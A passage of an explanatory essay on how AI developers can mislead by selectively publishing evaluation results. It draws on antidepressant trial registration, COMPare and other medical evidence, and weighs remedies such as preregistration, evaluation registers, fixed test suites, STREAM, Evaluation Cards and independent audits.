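Fairness is the simplest reason for requiring intent. Every developer leaves out some results, and if something later goes wrong, critics will be able to find one that looks like a warning. It would be harsh to treat Elif like Anna just because the four tests Elif honestly rejected turned out to be sound. A finding of fraud or misconduct can also end a career, so it should depend on what the person knew at the time.

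A strict rule could also make companies publish less. Suppose each safety result a developer publishes has an independent 1% chance of containing an honest mistake that breaks the law. The chance of at least one violation is about 10% if it publishes ten results and 33% if it publishes 40. The developer could reduce its risk by publishing only ten of the 40, but the 30 it withholds might be the ones outsiders need.

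One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explanation of the Act, thought that penalising false statements would do more good than harm as long as companies also had to say something sufficiently detailed about catastrophic risk. Another pointed out that companies already have reasons to avoid the subject. Both points are reasons to combine a ban on misleading statements with a duty to publish, as SB 53 does. However, a company can meet that duty with a short summary, so it does little to stop companies from staying silent about the details.

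Large developers are unlikely to stay silent for fear of a California fine, although they might for fear of bad publicity. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million.

The main argument against requiring intent is that outsiders can rarely prove it, because the evidence is in private messages and employees' memories. A regulator with subpoena powers might find out why Larch's two higher scores were left out, but by then customers could have been relying on the 58% for a year. The omission would have misled them just as badly if it had been an honest mistake.

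A rule that requires actual knowledge also rewards people for avoiding that knowledge, as David did. A rule based on negligence or reasonableness gives the person writing the system card a reason to ask how many times the team ran the test.

How far these arguments apply depends on the consequence. Correcting a misleading page is a small burden for a company that made an honest mistake, so there is no good reason to wait for proof of motive before requiring it. Large fines and accusations of fraud need more evidence of motive. Section 11 is the main exception, since it can impose heavy damages for an innocent mistake. But it applies to one formal document that a company has months to check before asking the public for money, while an evaluation team may have a few days to finish a system card.

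California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith is a sensible compromise for system cards. It protects Elif if she can explain her decision, but it doesn't let a company use its own failure to check as a defense. It would work better if the Act also explicitly covered omissions, as New York's original did, because the developer that reported 58% could still argue that it had made no misleading statement.

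## Which remedies work without proof of motive?

A penalty for fraud requires establishing what a company knew. Other remedies reveal missing results or prevent a company from choosing which results to publish, whatever its reasons. Medicine has tried several of these remedies, and researchers have measured how well they work.

### Antidepressants in journals and in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, and state beforehand how it will measure and analyse the results. Afterwards it submits the results of that analysis and the raw data, whereas journal editors see only the articles that researchers send them.

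In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues identified 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in the FDA's files, with 12,564 patients in total, and looked for a journal article on each trial.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive anyway | No article |
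|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 were positive, or 51%. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, so their size doesn't explain why they weren't published.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they were. Across all 74 trials, patients on the drug did better than patients on a placebo by 0.31 standard deviations on average. In the journals the figure was 0.41, or 32% higher. By the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15, so leaving out trials explains roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference. The rest came from how articles presented the trials they covered. In 11 of those trials, the drug had shown no significant benefit on the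 planned main measure, and the article highlighted a better result instead. Nine of those 11 articles didn't give the planned result.

Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether researchers and companies had held back the bad results or journals had turned them down. They could still measure the distortion because they could get a complete record. For eight of the drugs, they used paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. AI developers don't have to file anything comparable before they sell a model.

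### What public registration changed

The FDA's files were complete but hard to consult. A 2007 US law required companies and researchers to post the results of many trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of approved psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law. The share of trials with results on the website rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, 10 of the 29 trials without a positive result never appeared in a journal. After it, all six such trials did, although one article was misleading.

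Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11% for the older drugs by the same count, and the inflation of the drugs' effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Registration may not explain all of the improvement, because the newer trials were about three times as large, and results from larger trials vary less by chance, which leaves less to select from. All five negative trials of one newer drug, vilazodone, still went unpublished.

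Compliance is worse outside the group of trials that lead to an approved drug. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers have no results on the website, and in March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The FDA can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, but RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency had fined nobody in the previous five years. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Europe has done no better. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study that found half of European medicine trials in breach of a new transparency law.

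This contrast suggests that a register works best when the company needs something from whoever runs it. A company has a strong reason to keep its paperwork in order while it is seeking approval for a drug, but very little reason to do so after abandoning the drug.

Even a poorly enforced register lets outsiders count what is missing. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, lists overdue trials, their sponsors and how late they are, because the FDA doesn't publicly track this. The FDA's commissioner has accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some probably are, but the website also lists trials whose results a busy researcher forgot to post.

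### Checking the article against the plan

A registered plan does little good if nobody compares it with the published article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, taking between one and seven hours per trial. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that weren't in the plans, with no note that these had been added.

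All five journals had endorsed guidelines that let researchers change their outcomes if they declared the changes. Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared changes in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journal a correction letter about each. They deliberately left out any comment on the researchers' motives, which kept the letters factual. Even so, the journals published only 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every one. One journal told the team that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

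Later trials still had discrepancies between their registry entries and their published articles. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one in 74% of the late-stage trials it checked from high-impact journals. A reader who compares the two versions can see the discrepancy, but most doctors will read only the article.

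The rule Goldacre and colleagues applied would suit AI evaluations well. Elif, who sincerely thought four of her benchmarks were faulty, could leave them out of her table as long as she listed them and explained why, and nobody would have to judge her sincerity.

### Six remedies and one case

Suppose Larch's developer runs 20 benchmarks and would prefer to publish only the eight results that make Larch look best. The table shows how much outsiders would learn about the other 12 under each of six remedies.

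| Remedy | What outsiders would learn about the other 12 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Which of them the developer had promised to run | The developer can run the tests first and register afterwards |
| Public register of every evaluation | That the developer ran all 12, and the scores if the rules require them | The developer can leave runs off the register |
| Fixed test suite | Larch's scores on any of the 12 that are in the suite | It covers only the tests in the suite |
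| STREAM reporting standard | Nothing | It applies only to tests that the developer reports |
| Evaluation Cards | Any scores that someone else has published | It uses only published results |
| Outside audit | Everything, if the auditor may publish it | The auditor may depend on the developer |

### Naming the tests in advance

With preregistration, the developer publicly fixes which tests it will run and report before it knows the results. If it names all 20, readers will notice 12 missing rows. If it names only eight, they will never hear about the others, but the eight are fair evidence anyway, because the developer didn't choose them for their scores. (Rubin's argument that a claim doesn't need preregistration is persuasive when readers can see all 20 results, which is exactly what they can't do here.)

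A developer can also preregister thresholds. Larch's three virology scores of 62%, 61% and 58% average 60.3%, just above the level at which its developer had promised extra safeguards. If the developer had stated beforehand that it would use the average, it could not have relied on the 58% score.

A developer's obvious way to cheat is to run all 20 benchmarks privately and then "preregister" the best eight. Rerunning those eight removes the luck of the first runs but keeps the model's real strengths on those benchmarks. Suppose half of the variance in Larch's leads comes from lasting strengths and weaknesses, and half from luck in each run. On fresh runs, the eight benchmarks would still show an average lead of about 0.9 points for a model that is no better overall, roughly half the 1.9 points the developer would get by publishing its original scores. Registering before training ends would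 make this harder, although the developer could still learn a lot from earlier snapshots of the model.

Some tests require testers to make many more choices than a benchmark does. In an "uplift" trial, testers give only some participants access to an AI model and measure how much better they do than the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of "many hidden degrees of freedom" in such trials, including the choice of model version, prompts, data cleaning and analysis. It also sets a much stricter p-value threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

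Preregistration seems to be rare in AI. The Evaluation Cards database has a field for a preregistration link, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some preregistrations may exist that the project missed, since it leaves collecting them to other systems.

### A register of every evaluation

A public register would list each evaluation when it starts and its result when it ends. Readers could then see that 12 evaluations are missing from Larch's launch table.

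The register would help even if it listed only the evaluations and not their scores, because readers need to know how many were run to apply Komiyama and Maehara's stricter statistical test.

An AI register would need a definition of what counts as an evaluation. Developers test their models throughout training, and few readers would want a record of every snapshot. The US trial law exempts the earliest trials of new drugs, and an AI register could similarly cover only versions that the developer is considering for release. But developers could evade a narrow rule by calling their release candidates something else, and the rule might have missed most of the 27 versions that Meta tested on Arena. Registering the number of versions tested, without a full set of scores for each, would take little work and would have given readers the most important fact about Meta's testing.

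A developer could also leave a bad run unregistered, which is hard to detect when the test runs on the developer's own computers. When someone else hosts the test, as Arena does, the host can publish every attempt without relying on the developer's honesty. Otherwise, the register depends on employees who are willing to report omissions and on a regulator that actually imposes penalties, and the FDA has a poor record of imposing fines.

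A program could find bad results in a register with thousands of entries, so customers wouldn't have to read it themselves. This answers another objection, that such a register would hide bad results more thoroughly than any appendix. Trial records have standard fields, so the Oxford site can use a program to go through all of them and pick out the late ones. A similar program could list every benchmark that Larch's developer ran but left out of its launch table. A 200-page system card is harder to search this way because each developer arranges its own differently.

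### The same tests for every release

The developer can't choose its eight best benchmarks if someone else has already chosen the tests. Vals AI, the evaluation company behind *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, runs its own suite on new models from the leading developers. In September 2026 it covered Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 within two days of each other.

Its overall index can give a different impression from a launch announcement. On 6 October, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.1% on the index and the Max version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 58.2%, although Muse Spark had been slightly ahead of Astra on DeepSWE at launch. Both results may be right, since the index covers much more than long programming tasks, but Meta didn't choose what went into it.

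If a suite happened to contain ten of Larch's 20 benchmarks, it would reveal about six of the missing 12 on average. If Larch and Rowan are equally good, Larch's expected lead across the ten would be zero, which is correct.

Fixed suites have their own biases. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five particular models had failed. This made any new model look better than those five, even if nobody meant to favour it. A suite also becomes less informative as developers learn what is in it and train for it.

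NIST, the US standards agency, is trying to avoid that last problem. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a programme that grades models on data nobody else has. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* adds that participation is voluntary, the first of four phases accepts only a few outside models, and NIST warns against reading too much into early results. A developer that expects a bad score can stay away, as David would.

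### Describing each test properly

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to
- how the testers built and graded it
- elicitation
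- the model's scores
- how humans or other comparisons did
- what the developer concluded

Developers can use it as a template, and outsiders can use it to grade reports, as Reed and colleagues did with three from 2025.

Several criteria directly address selection. A developer should state how many times it ran the test and give representative statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. On the virology test, that would reveal the 62% and the 61%. The developer should also state what result would have changed its conclusion, whether it had preregistered this, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether any of them had notable disagreements. Reporting disagreements could reveal a worried engineer's objection, which a table of scores would not show.

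But STREAM covers how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is or which tests are missing. Larch's developer could get full marks by perfectly describing the eight benchmarks it chose.

NIST AI 800-2 is NIST's broader, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. The latest version appears to be the initial public draft of January 2026, on which NIST took comments until 31 March. The draft asks evaluators to define their objectives and then pick benchmarks that meet them. Readers could check Larch's table against a written objective, though it would not reveal the other 12 scores. The guide from the international network NAAIMES (2026), which advises testers to record discarded settings, does not cover how to interpret results and refers readers to the NIST draft for tests of AI agents. On 24 November NIST also asked for comments on a separate draft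 about uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Evaluation Cards

The remedies so far mostly depend on what developers agree to do. *Evaluation Cards* instead collects what developers and others have already published and shows readers what is missing, without giving grades. Its June 2026 analysis covers 101,955 results. Researchers see the technical details, while regulators and other readers get a plain-language version, where they might read that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

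It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. In the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. The software may have missed some settings that developers described in prose, but outsiders evidently aren't much better at reporting them.

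Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of such pairs, so readers usually have nothing to compare a score with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than 5%. The 5% cut-off takes no account of random noise, and the testers often used different settings, which may help explain why agreement looks much weaker here than the close match between Epoch AI and developers on GPQA Diamond.

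Results that only the developer had reported were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and least common for safety benchmarks (0.8%). But the database can only include published results, and many safety tests are the developer's own and are never released in a form that others could rerun. The low figure for safety therefore doesn't mean that outsiders check most of a developer's safety claims.

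The same limit applies to Larch. If outsiders had tested Larch on five of the 12 missing benchmarks and published the scores, a reader could find those five scores in one place, but would find no record of the seven benchmarks that only the developer ran.

### Secret questions and hazardous details

Publishing a test's questions can spoil it, because they may end up in the next model's training data. Wohnig and colleagues propose a system called PeerBench, which would run benchmarks more like school exams. Test writers first publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers, which would no longer match if anyone changed them. The models then run in a sealed environment that records every input and output. In each round, the organisers replace some questions, and they can release the old ones for outsiders to check against the fingerprint.

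A developer could use the same technique to preregister its tests without telling competitors what they are. It would publish a fingerprint of its list before testing and reveal the list at launch. But it could still cherry-pick by publishing fingerprints of many lists and revealing only the one that turned out best, so somebody has to make sure that it registers only one list per model.

Hazardous details need a different solution, because nobody should release them later either. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of its public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This covers questions about pathogens and the methods used to get dangerous answers. It doesn't justify hiding how many tests the developer ran, and it doesn't apply to Larch's missing benchmark scores.

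### Auditors who can see the unpublished results

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders who see only public information can't tell whether a company "softened or withheld" negative findings. They want independent auditors to examine internal records, interview staff and see how the company uses its computing power. If the records show computing time for 20 benchmarks and the company's report mentions eight, an auditor could find the other 12 and ask about them.

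The proposal has four levels of assurance. It recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. The second relies less on the company's own statements and gives the auditor more access, and is the proposal's near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, so an audit today can catch an omission that shows up in the records but might miss one that a company has worked hard to conceal.

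Auditors may go easy on a company that pays them and could hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises public companies' auditors. They don't claim that this solves the payment problem, and they call for urgent work on alternatives. Several contributors work for organisations that test or assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have both expertise in audits and an interest in the demand for them.

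Even a well-paid, fully independent auditor wouldn't help customers much if the company could edit the findings, as Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly sought to do with outside evaluators. The contract should specify what the company can remove before the work begins. It could let the company remove trade secrets and hazardous details, but not the number of tests the company ran or the statement that Larch lost most of the tests the company left out.
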